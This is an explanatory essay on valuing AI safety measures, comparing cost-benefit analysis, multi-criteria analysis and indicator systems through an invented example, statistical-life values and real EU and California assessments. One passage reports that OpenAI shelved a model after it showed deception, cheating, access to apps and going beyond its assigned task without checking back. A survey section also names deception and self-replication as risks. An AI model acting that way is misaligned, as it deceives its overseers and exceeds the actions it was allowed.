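# Cost-benefit analysis versus multi-criteria valuation of AI safety measures

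## The decision and three ways to value its options

An AI safety measure is any rule, practice or spending meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. A developer might test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A legislature might require developers to publish safety reports, or give people the right to have a human review a decision a computer made about them. The costs of these measures include staff, computing time and delayed products. The benefits are harder to value in money, because many are harms that do not happen and some have no market price.

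Governments have long used cost-benefit analysis to weigh costs against benefits of this sort. An analyst expresses every effect of a policy as a sum of money, adds up the sums and checks whether the total is positive. The French engineer Jules Dupuit set out the basic idea in 1844, and the US government adopted it for flood control in the 1930s. US federal regulators have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. How they should do this is less settled. The Biden administration finalised new instructions in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded them in January 2025.

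Almost everyone agrees that a government should weigh what a safety measure achieves against what it costs, but people disagree about whether a single sum of money can express what the measure is worth. One school holds that money can measure everything, or nearly everything. Another would keep lives, fairness, public concern and people's power over decisions that affect them as separate criteria, at least until late in the analysis and perhaps permanently.

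### An invented decision

Suppose a government faces the following choice. The figures are round numbers made up to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of the real risk from AI.

If the government does nothing, there is a 1% chance that an event made possible by AI will kill one million people in the next ten years. That amounts to 10,000 expected deaths over the decade, or 1,000 a year. These figures are averages over a 99% chance that no one dies and a 1% chance that a million people do.

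The government has three options. Under option A, developers publish safety reports. Under option B, independent testers examine each model before its release. Option C is option B plus a right to human review of automated decisions, which would cover 30 million people a year.

| | No action | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $0 | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
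| Chance of the event over ten years | 1% | 0.98% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 980 | 800 | 800 |
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| People per year with a right to human review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 million |

The percentage cuts are relative to the original 1% chance of catastrophe. Option B cuts that chance by 20%, to 0.8%, and option A cuts it by 2%, to 0.98%. Option C's additional $3 billion a year pays only for the right to human review, which does nothing about the catastrophe.

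For simplicity, a death prevented in year ten counts as much as one prevented in year one, and the same goes for dollars. Economists usually discount, meaning that they give later costs and benefits less weight. Leaving discounting out amounts to choosing a discount rate of zero, according to *Environmental cost-benefit analysis*, a chapter in a handbook by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

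### What people would pay, and what they would accept

Cost-benefit analysts value a benefit by the most that the people who receive it would give up to have it, which is their *willingness to pay*. Analysts can also value a loss by what people would pay to avoid it. But where people have a legitimate right to what they are losing, the OECD prescribes *willingness to accept*, the smallest compensation for which they would agree to the loss.

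Analysts estimate these amounts from people's behavior, such as how much extra they spend on a safer product, or from surveys. For deaths, they usually estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction.

When economists measured both willingness to pay and willingness to accept, they found that willingness to accept tends to be higher, sometimes much higher. They had long assumed the two would be so close that analysts could use either.

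This affects the value of option C. If nobody has a right to human review today, the option is worth what people would pay to get one. But suppose the law already gave them that right and the government wanted to abolish it to save $3 billion a year. The analyst would then have to ask what people would accept in return for giving it up, and the answer would probably be larger, even though the right and the people are the same. The problem is more acute for the risk of catastrophe, where the valuation depends on whether the public is buying safety it does not yet own or developers are taking away safety the public already owns. That is a question about rights, on which economists have no special expertise, and someone has to answer it before the pricing can start.

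Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, worries that a technical debate about which valuation measure to use can obscure whether the gains justify the harms. He thinks it is more useful to ask that question directly when some people benefit and others bear the cost. Most AI safety measures fit that description, since the people a catastrophe would kill are mostly not the people who pay for testing.

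### When the winners could compensate the losers

Adding up gains and losses across people requires a principle that permits it. The most cautious is the Pareto condition, under which a policy is an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Almost no real policy meets this condition. Under it, any developer forced to pay for testing could veto option B.

In the late 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test. A policy passes if the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose the people whom option B protects would together give up more than $2 billion a year for that protection. Option B then passes, because they could reimburse whoever bears its $2 billion cost and still come out ahead. An earlier economist, Arthur Pigou, had thought the compensation should actually be paid, but the practice of cost-benefit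 analysis followed Kaldor and Hicks, so a policy can pass even if the losers are never compensated.

A test like this has two advantages over a referendum. In a referendum, a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal, while sums of money reflect how strongly people feel. Observing what consumers do is also much cheaper than holding a referendum on every policy. Munda (2017), in *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, a report for the European Commission's research service, lists these advantages and then disputes them. How much people offer depends on how much money they have as well as how strongly they feel. A rich person who offers twice as much as a poor one does not necessarily want the thing twice as badly, and an analyst who adds the two offers together implicitly accepts the existing distribution of income.

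Munda also reproduces a passage from Kaldor's 1939 article that is hard to reconcile with confident uses of the test. Kaldor conceded that a rise in national income might not be enough to show that a policy passes, because people can also suffer non-financial losses. One of his examples was people who feel that a policy involves "an interference with their individual freedom". The gains would have to be large enough to make up for those losses too. So the test as Kaldor stated it already covers the sort of thing that option C protects, but it doesn't help an analyst work out how large the gains would have to be.

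Hammitt's *Positive versus Normative Justifications for Benefit-Cost Analysis* distinguishes two rationales for the test, and what a government learns when a policy passes depends on which one it adopts. Under the "positive" rationale, passing means that the winners could in theory compensate the losers, which is a factual claim. Under the "normative" rationale, passing means that the policy makes society better, perhaps because the analysis approximates a utilitarian sum of everyone's welfare or protects officials from errors of judgement. A minister deciding whether to adopt option B needs the normative claim, but the arithmetic alone supports only the positive one.

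### One scale or several

Cost-benefit analysis is one of several methods for valuing a decision's options. In *Which Methods Are Useful to Justify Public Policies?*, the philosopher Hirsch Hadorn (2021) divides these methods into three types by how many scales an analyst uses to measure effects and how many to rank the options. She considers no type best in general.

**Cost-benefit analysis** uses a single scale for both jobs. The analyst puts a money value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and ranks the options by their totals. For example, the Stern Review, a well-known 2007 British report on the economics of climate change, compared action with inaction in terms of consumption, health, education and the environment, and concluded that the benefits of strong early action far outweighed the costs. For the invented decision,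 an analyst would put a dollar value on the 200 deaths and on the right to review for 30 million people, then subtract the $5 billion.

Defenders of the method call it neutral because people may be willing to pay for something for any reason, including a moral one. Hirsch Hadorn rejects this. She argues that the analyst replaces people's different reasons with a single one the analyst has chosen, the level of demand, without saying so. She cites a 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which concluded that human lives vary in monetary value because the cost of saving a life differs from country to country. This was defensible as a statement about demand and costs, but many people took it as a statement about what lives are worth, and there was a public outcry.

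The defenders reply, with good reason, that decisions imply money values whether or not anyone writes them down. The OECD gives the example of a government that picks a policy costing $150 million over one costing $100 million. That government must believe the more expensive policy brings at least $50 million more in benefits. By the same reasoning, a government that picks option C over option B values the right to human review at $3 billion a year or more. This seems correct, but it only gives a minimum value once somebody has made the choice. It does not show that an analyst could have found the value beforehand, when it would have been useful.

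**Multi-criteria decision analysis** measures options on several scales, then combines the scores to rank them. Experts or officials choose the criteria, score each option on every criterion, weight the criteria and combine the results. Ideally they use swing weights, which reflect how much it matters to move from the worst option to the best on one criterion. The Swiss stock exchange group SIX, for example, combines environmental, social and governance scores into a single grade for each company, on a twelve-step scale from D to A. Good governance can then offset a poor environmental record, and an investor who sees only the grade cannot tell. SIX limits this problem by excluding from its index any company that earns 5% or more of its sales in a sector such as tobacco or coal. For options A, B and C, a panel would score deaths prevented, human review and cost separately, and the option with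 the highest weighted total would rank first.

The two methods are closer than their advocates sometimes suggest. The OECD's *CBA and other decision-making approaches*, a later chapter of the same handbook, gives an example in which a policy scores 10, 5 and 30 on three effects and costs 50. With weights of 4, 6 and 10 on the effects and 1 on cost, the total is 40 + 30 + 300 − 50 = 320, and the policy goes ahead. If the three weights are the prices a cost-benefit analyst would have used, this calculation is a cost-benefit analysis. Raising the weight on cost to 8 reduces the total to 370 − 400 = −30, and the policy is rejected.

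So the disagreement is largely about who sets the weights. In cost-benefit analysis, they come from what members of the public would pay, which the OECD likens to votes that count for more when the voter has a higher income. In multi-criteria analysis, they generally come from unelected experts.

**Indicator systems** use several scales and don't combine them into one score. Switzerland monitors its sustainable development with 73 indicators on 12 subjects, from social cohesion to natural resources. For each indicator, officials compare the observed trend with the desired one and report the result as positive, negative or unchanged. The table of options above is a small indicator system, with separate rows and no total.

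An indicator system can still eliminate options, because an analyst may discard any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. In the invented decision, however, none of the four options is dominated. Doing nothing is cheapest, option A costs less than B, B prevents more deaths than A and costs less than C, and only C provides human review. If the analyst removes the indicator for human review, B dominates C, because C prevents the same 200 deaths at two and a half times the cost. Adding indicators makes elimination harder, and with 73 of them an analyst could rarely eliminate anything. Hirsch Hadorn therefore thinks that this kind of ranking makes sense only with a handful of indicators, and that whoever selects them should have to justify the selection.

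Real governments mix the types. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending and should also use for regulations, tells officials to monetise costs and benefits where possible. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also takes in effects nobody can monetise, the distribution of gains and losses, and risk. Officials present all of this in a summary table, with the cost-benefit result as one entry among several. The current edition follows HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), in which the finance ministry acknowledged a continued over-emphasis on the ratio of benefits to costs and promised to make clear that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. Under rules like these, officials appraising option C would price what they could and describe the right to human review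 in words if they could not price it. A minister could then choose option C even if its priced benefits came to less than $5 billion a year.

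## Listing what a safety measure changes and what it costs

Whichever method a government uses, someone first has to work out what would happen with the safety measure and without it. The differences are the measure's effects, and the rest of the analysis depends on the list of these effects. When the European Union assessed its AI law, choices at this stage changed the estimated cost of compliance by a factor of about three.

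### The baseline

The *baseline* is analysts' forecast of the world without the measure. They can't assume present conditions will continue, because developers, courts and other governments will keep acting whether or not the measure passes.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, assessed a set of privacy and AI rules for the state of California. They counted only the "regulatory delta", their term for duties that go beyond existing law. This excluded duties that many of the businesses already had under European data protection law or other states' privacy laws with similar content. They also assumed that every business fully complies with existing law, which simplifies the analysis but is surely false. If the new rules lead some businesses to start obeying existing law, both the costs and the benefits will be larger than estimated.

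A mistaken baseline would distort the invented decision too. Suppose the government's 1% chance of catastrophe assumes no testing, but developers will test half the models covered by option B at their own expense. If those tests work as well as independent ones, the true baseline is 0.9%. Option B then prevents 100 deaths a year instead of 200, and adds $1 billion in costs instead of $2 billion. The cost per death prevented stays the same, but an analyst who corrects only the deaths or only the costs will get that figure wrong by a factor of two.

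Things can also get worse without a measure, and the lack of a rule can delay the use of a technology. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, cites forecasts of a European AI market worth €32–66 billion by 2025, but warns that they ignore possible backlashes. In 2020, after claims that facial recognition was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Hospitals were also slow to use CT scans to diagnose COVID because they were reluctant to rely on uncertified technology.

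### Harm that moves elsewhere

Some measures shift harm instead of reducing it. The Commission accepts that developers may respond to rules on high-risk AI by investing in applications the rules don't cover. This shift reduces harm only if the regulators have correctly identified which applications are dangerous. The Commission sees no reason for high-risk development to leave Europe, since foreign companies selling in Europe must meet the same requirements. This is a fair point about investment, but European companies that sell only abroad need not comply, so the rules don't protect people who use their products there.

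Suppose a quarter of the risk that option B removes reappears in countries that require no tests. The worldwide chance of catastrophe then falls from 1% to 0.85%, and option B prevents 150 deaths a year instead of 200. A government that counts only its own residents would get a different figure, so it has to state whose deaths it is counting.

### Compliance, delay and forgone benefits

The cost of a safety measure includes more than the bills developers pay. Option B's $2 billion a year might break down like this:

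| Part of option B's cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Developers' staff and computing time | $0.8 billion |
| Fees for independent testers | $0.5 billion |
| Government supervision | $0.1 billion |
| Later access to new models | $0.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.0 billion** |

The delay figure assumes that testing delays 20 models a year by one month each, and that each model would have brought its users $30 million a month in benefits beyond those of the model they already have. If the analyst instead counted everything users gain from having an AI model at all, say $300 million a month, the cost of delay would come to $6 billion, three times the correct total for the whole option.

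OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, shows what such an estimate would involve. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The forgone benefit was an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

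Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month, so they lost only the improvement over it, and only until OpenAI or a competitor offered something as good. OpenAI may have lost more if customers went to its competitors, but those sales would mostly be a transfer between companies, not a loss to society.

An analysis of a law requiring tests before release should not count the benefits or costs of OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, because OpenAI acted on its own standards. Shelving the model did not remove all of the risk, since a model can do harm inside the company that built it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe too.

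OpenAI had recently made a similar decision, slowing the release of an earlier Astra model because of its "critical" cybersecurity abilities, TechSpot reported. Slowing AI as a whole would also reduce economic growth, and that loss would be much larger and more disputed.

### California's $282 billion

California's rules require larger businesses that handle a lot of personal data to have their cybersecurity audited every year. Businesses must also assess the risks before using personal data in certain ways, such as selling it or automating important decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The rules also give people rights over those automated decisions. The 2024 draft required a business to let people opt out of such a decision unless it offered an appeal to a qualified human or met another exception. That is close to the right to human review in option C.

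The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August and September 2025, puts the benefits at $282 billion over ten years and the costs at $4.8 billion, a ratio of nearly 59 to 1. State law encourages agencies to put a dollar value on benefits but doesn't require it, and this agency did so for only one, a reduction in cybercrime. It described the other benefits in words. These include less discrimination, more transparency and more control for people over their personal information.

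The cybercrime savings presumably come from the audits and perhaps the risk assessments. The agency says it lacks information on the relative benefits of the two. The rights over automated decisions do little to stop cybercrime, so nearly all of their value must come from benefits that nobody priced.

This matters because the agency assessed the rules as a package, and the savings from reduced cybercrime are so large that the package would pass even if the rights over automated decisions were worthless. Likewise, if preventing 200 deaths were worth more than $5 billion, option C would show a net benefit even if nobody wanted human review, and the $3 billion for that review would go unexamined. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the benefits of each separable part with its own cost.

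The cybercrime estimate also needs scrutiny because the annual benefit grows by nearly 70% a year, from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. Almost 40% of the ten-year total comes in the final year. Even so, only 2% of the claimed savings would cover the package's $4.8 billion cost.

The agency adds that the unquantified benefits are "much more significant" than the unquantified costs. This compares two things that nobody has measured, though readers could easily take it to mean that the unpriced benefits exceed the $282 billion. The comparison may well be right, but readers can't check it from the form.

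The agency's comparison with alternatives is stranger:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less stringent alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| More stringent alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

A weaker version of the rules appears to cost more than the rules themselves, and a stronger version appears to achieve less. The agency probably re-estimated its final rules but kept older figures for the alternatives. In 2024 Behnke and colleagues estimated that the less stringent package would cost about 31% less than the rules then proposed, and the more stringent one 83% more. Given the packages' listed costs of $7.8 billion and $19.6 billion, both percentages imply an original cost of roughly $11 billion for the proposed rules. If that is right, the estimated cost of the rules fell by more than half between the draft and the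 final version, and the table compares options against different starting points.

Businesses commonly object that rules like these will drive away investment and customers, and the agency concedes part of this. The final statement says that compliance will cut into profits and investment and may divert some business to other states. The 2024 assessment used a model of the state's economy in which a $3.5 billion direct cost initially reduced investment by $31 billion and state GDP by $27 billion. In the model, the trend later reversed as savings from reduced cybercrime accumulated. Adding the $3.5 billion to the $27 billion would be double counting, because the fall in GDP already includes the effects of the direct cost.

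### How the EU costed its AI Act

The European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to binding rules for every AI system. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

To cost them, it used a standard method for regulatory paperwork. The analyst lists the tasks that each requirement creates, estimates how long they take and multiplies the time by an hourly wage. The figures came from a team of contractors, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, who assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission used their estimates for each requirement but left two of the five out of its total for developers:

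| Requirement | Estimated cost | Counted in the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, the system's user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, competent developers do this anyway |
| **Total** | **€29,277** | **€10,780** |

Both then cut their totals by about a third, mainly because companies would do some of the work without a law. This lowers the contractors' figure to around €18,700 and the Commission's to €6,000–7,000. The Commission may have subtracted some of the same work twice, once by dropping robustness and accuracy and again through the general reduction. The contractors also describe their figure as an annual cost, while the Commission treats its own as a fixed cost for each new system.

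Leaving out human oversight is harder to defend. The Commission excludes it from its estimate for the whole economy and reports it separately, at €5,000–8,000 a year where a system needs it. But the Commission also argues that it makes no economic difference whether a rule falls on the developer or the user, since developers pass their costs on. By that reasoning, the estimate should include the cost of oversight whichever of them bears it. Human oversight is also the requirement most like option C's right to review.

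The Commission estimated that compliance for all high-risk systems would cost a total of €100–500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. The contractors' total of €1.6–3.3 billion covered the global industry. If Europe accounts for 22% of that, as the Commission assumes elsewhere, its share is about €350–730 million, which overlaps with the Commission's range.

The gap is more serious for a small company without a formal system for managing quality. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. By the Commission's own figures, the average small or medium-sized business produces only €174,000 of value a year. The Commission assumed that companies needing outside certification would already have such a system. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for external lawyers and consultants.

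The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records two verdicts by the Commission's internal review board on drafts of this impact assessment. The first, after a meeting in December 2020, was negative, partly because the draft did not show clearly how large the costs would be for the regulated systems. The second was positive, but the board still found that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. It asked the Commission to explain where and why these figures differed from those in the contractors' study.

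There were no comparable figures to dispute for the benefits. A table attached to the board's opinion lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", which it defines as impossible to calculate. It lists trust in AI as something an analyst could in theory quantify with much more data or many assumptions. Putting safety and rights in the same row seems a mistake, because governments routinely price deaths and injuries, even if it may be impossible to price a violation of someone's rights.

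Without a figure for benefits, the Commission judged its options on effectiveness, efficiency, consistency with other policies and proportionality. It scored them with symbols, from "0" for no better than the baseline to "+++" for much better, and gave the criteria no explicit weights. This method is closer to an indicator system than to cost-benefit analysis.

Binding rules for all AI did best on safety and rights, but the Commission rejected them as disproportionate and not cost-effective. It reasoned that the extra cost would bring little benefit, because most of the additional systems covered pose little risk and don't depend on public trust. That is plausible, but the extra cost was roughly €3–6 billion in 2025, so the Commission implicitly judged the extra protection to be worth less than that, after declaring such protection impossible to value.

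The Commission was more open about one trade-off. Some recruitment software might be profitable only if its developer did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission says that the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business in such a case. It counts the forgone benefit and then overrides it, which is clearer than leaving the benefit off the list.

### What 272 experts ranked

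An analyst might turn to expert opinion because there is so little evidence on benefits. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

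The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further action specific to AI. The average was 21.5% for dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as deception or self-replication, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. These two risks and competition between developers tied for the highest average severity, followed by the concentration of power and false information.

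These probabilities are not comparable with the 1% in the invented decision, which concerns deaths alone. A $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, since equating the two would value a life at only $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They also warn that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts, and tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

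The experts also considered a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% both for dangerous abilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. They still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The difference between the two scenarios can't be treated as the benefit of safety measures, because the survey did not specify any measures and the experts may have imagined different ones. The scenario with safety efforts also assumes that those efforts are cost-effective, which a cost-benefit analysis is supposed to test.

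Saeri and colleagues write that their ranking is based on "perceived danger, not on a cost-benefit analysis of addressing each risk". They did not ask which measures work or how much those measures cost. A government with a fixed budget might do more good by reducing a moderate risk cheaply than by tackling a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

### The missing evidence on effectiveness

In the invented decision, independent testing cuts the chance of catastrophe by 20%. None of these sources provides a real number like that for AI. The European Commission says its requirements would make violations "much less likely", but doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI's tests found enough problems with a model to stop its release, but nobody will observe what the model would have done if customers had used it.

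For common harms, governments could collect better evidence. Under California's 2024 draft rules, a business that handled enough personal data would have needed an annual audit if its revenue exceeded about $28 million. Researchers could compare data breaches at similar businesses just above and just below that line. If the audits work, businesses above the line should have fewer breaches.

This approach would not work for a rare catastrophe. No realistic record of past events could distinguish a 1% chance per decade from a 0.8% chance, so an estimate of option B's effect would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often testers find dangerous flaws and whether developers then fix them. The result depends heavily on that estimate. If testing reduces the risk by 5% instead of 20%, option B prevents 50 deaths a year instead of 200, and the cost per death prevented rises from $10 million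 to $40 million.

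## Pricing deaths and other harms

Option B costs $10 million for each death it prevents. To judge whether that is a good use of money, a cost-benefit analyst needs a dollar value for preventing a death, and estimates it from what people will pay for their own safety.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year and would pay up to $1,420 to remove it. On average, one of them would die without the risk reduction. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,420 = $14.2 million to prevent that one expected death, and this amount is their value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in their risk gives the same figure ($1,420 ÷ 0.0001).

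Each person in this example has traded some money for a small change in risk. The VSL is the rate at which they made that trade, not a price they put on their own life. People have misunderstood the term so often that officials in Britain and Canada prefer "value of a prevented fatality", according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) restricts its guidance to policies that protect whole groups, and excludes decisions about a known individual and compensation claims. A government that spends $50 million to rescue one trapped miner is therefore not contradicting its own VSL.

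Economists derive the VSL from expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *w* be the person's wealth and *p* the probability of dying during the period. Let *u(w)* be the utility of living with that wealth, and *v(w)* the utility of dying and leaving it to heirs. Expected utility is then

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w)

The most a person would pay for a small cut in *p* is the amount that leaves this sum unchanged. Per unit of risk, it comes to

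VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

where *u′* and *v′* are the extra utility from one more dollar in each case. The top line is the utility gap between living and dying. The bottom line is the expected marginal utility of wealth, or how much one more dollar matters to the person on average.

For example, suppose living is worth 14,200 more units of utility to someone than dying, and an extra $1,000 is worth one unit. Their VSL is $14.2 million. If they become rich enough that an extra $1,000 is worth only half a unit, their VSL doubles to $28.4 million, even if the gap between living and dying stays the same. A high VSL can therefore mean that someone badly wants to live or that they don't much need the money.

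### Wages and surveys

Economists can estimate the VSL from people's behavior, a method called *revealed preference*. They compare the pay of jobs that carry different risks of death but are otherwise similar. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death pays $1,420 more a year, the implied VSL is $14.2 million. Purchases of safety equipment such as helmets provide similar evidence.

These studies use choices involving real money, but their estimates can be too low or too high. Workers may underestimate the danger or have no better job available, and the people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous work. These factors make the pay premium smaller than a typical, well-informed person would demand. But dangerous jobs are often dirty and exhausting too, and an economist who can't separate these effects will attribute the whole premium to the risk of death. Wage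 data also don't cover children or retired people.

The alternative is *stated preference*, in which researchers describe a reduction in risk and ask people what they would pay for it. This works for any risk and any group of adults. But respondents tend to overstate what they would pay because they don't have to hand over the money, and many find it hard to think about small probabilities. Some answer "nothing" to protest against the question.

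The United States has historically relied on behavior and Europe on surveys, though US agencies now use both. There is less choice for AI, because hardly anyone buys their own protection from an AI catastrophe. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had the same difficulty when it considered how to value an additional year of life. HSE's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* concluded that the UK had no suitable behavioral data, so a survey was the only viable option.

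### Official values

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up 56% from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the value it adopted in 2013 for prices and real incomes each year, so the increase does not reflect new research showing that people care more about safety.

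The US health department uses almost the same central value, $14.1 million for 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) also gives a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million, a more than threefold range.

The OECD's estimates are lower. The OECD combined more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, and reports average VSLs of $7.1–8.5 million for its members and other high-income countries and about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries, a gap that raises questions of fairness.

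Official values can also change abruptly. New Zealand's transport agency raised its VSL from NZ$5 million in 2022 to NZ$12.5 million in 2023, while other agencies in the same government kept much lower figures. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a VSL of $26 million for children, double the adult figure. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026, objecting in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. The commission also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to justify rules it wanted. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would no longer price certain health effects of air pollution at all, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory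 Benefits* (2026).

### What the three options are worth

If only deaths are counted, options A and B pass a cost-benefit test but option C fails. At $14.2 million per death, the 20 deaths that A prevents each year are worth $0.284 billion, more than its cost of $0.2 billion. B and C each prevent 200 deaths, worth $2.84 billion, which is more than B's cost of $2 billion but less than C's cost of $5 billion.

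Other official values give different results:

| VSL | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (US health department, low) | −$0.07 billion | −$0.68 billion | −$3.68 billion |
| $8.5 million (OECD, top of range for rich countries) | −$0.03 billion | −$0.30 billion | −$3.30 billion |
| $14.2 million (US transport department) | +$0.08 billion | +$0.84 billion | −$2.16 billion |
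| $21.5 million (US health department, high) | +$0.23 billion | +$2.30 billion | −$0.70 billion |

Options A and B break even at exactly $10 million. An analyst using the American central value would approve both options, while one using the OECD's average would reject both, even if the analysts agreed on everything about AI.

British health and safety law can require a risk-reducing measure even if it fails a cost-benefit test. The measure must be taken unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. At a VSL of $8.5 million, option B costs 18% more than its benefits are worth, which is hardly a gross disproportion.

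Option C fails at every value in the table because its extra $3 billion a year prevents no deaths. To justify that cost, the right to human review has to be worth $100 a year for each of the 30 million people it covers.

### Why the VSL fails for large risks

The VSL is a rate for small changes in risk, and the risk to each person in the invented decision is small. If the country has 100 million people, a 1% chance that a million of them die gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying over the decade. Option B removes a fifth of that risk, which is 1 in 50,000 over the decade, or 1 in 500,000 per year. At a VSL of $14.2 million, this reduction is worth $28.40 a year to each person, which most people could pay without changing the rest of their spending much.

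Suppose someone faces a 10% risk of death. Multiplying that risk by the same VSL implies that they would pay $1.42 million to remove it, which is more than most people own. This overstates what they would pay, because each payment leaves them poorer and makes their remaining dollars more valuable to them. In the formula, the marginal utility of wealth rises and the VSL falls.

The size of the error depends on the person's finances and preferences. For example, a person might have $3 million in lifetime resources, including future earnings, and gain the same utility from every doubling of wealth but none from leaving money to heirs. If their VSL for tiny risks is $14.2 million, they would pay at most $3 million × (1 − e^(−4.73p)) to remove a risk *p*.

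| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most this person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $139,000 |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $1.13 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $2.72 million |

For a 1% risk, the multiplication gives a figure that is only slightly too high, at least for someone this well off. For a 50% risk, it gives more than twice what the person has. Willingness to accept isn't limited by a person's wealth, and there may be no sum for which someone would agree to a large chance of death. For large risks, the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept can matter more than the choice of VSL.

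In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. At that figure, avoiding a 1% risk of human extinction is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

The VSL also gives a million deaths in one catastrophe the same value as a million deaths in separate accidents. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is worse has to account for the difference separately.

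### Injury and mental illness

AI can also harm people without killing them, and the OECD recommends valuing illness and suffering separately from deaths. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, prices each physical injury as a fraction of the VSL. Its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) sets the fraction at 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. With a VSL of $14.2 million, these come to about $43,000, $1.5 million and $8.4 million. The agency then adds financial costs, such as medical bills, lost work and legal fees.

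This would work well for a crash involving a self-driving truck, but less well for a chatbot that worsens a user's depression, because that harm depends heavily on how long it lasts. Health economists would measure the harm in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. If someone's health score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for two years, they lose 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 QALYs.

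The US health department converts QALYs into money by dividing the VSL by the number of QALYs an average 40-year-old can still expect, which is 33.6, or 19.5 with future years discounted at 3%. Dividing a VSL of $14.1 million by 19.5 gives roughly the department's central value of $726,000 per QALY. At that value, the two years of depression are a loss of about $436,000.

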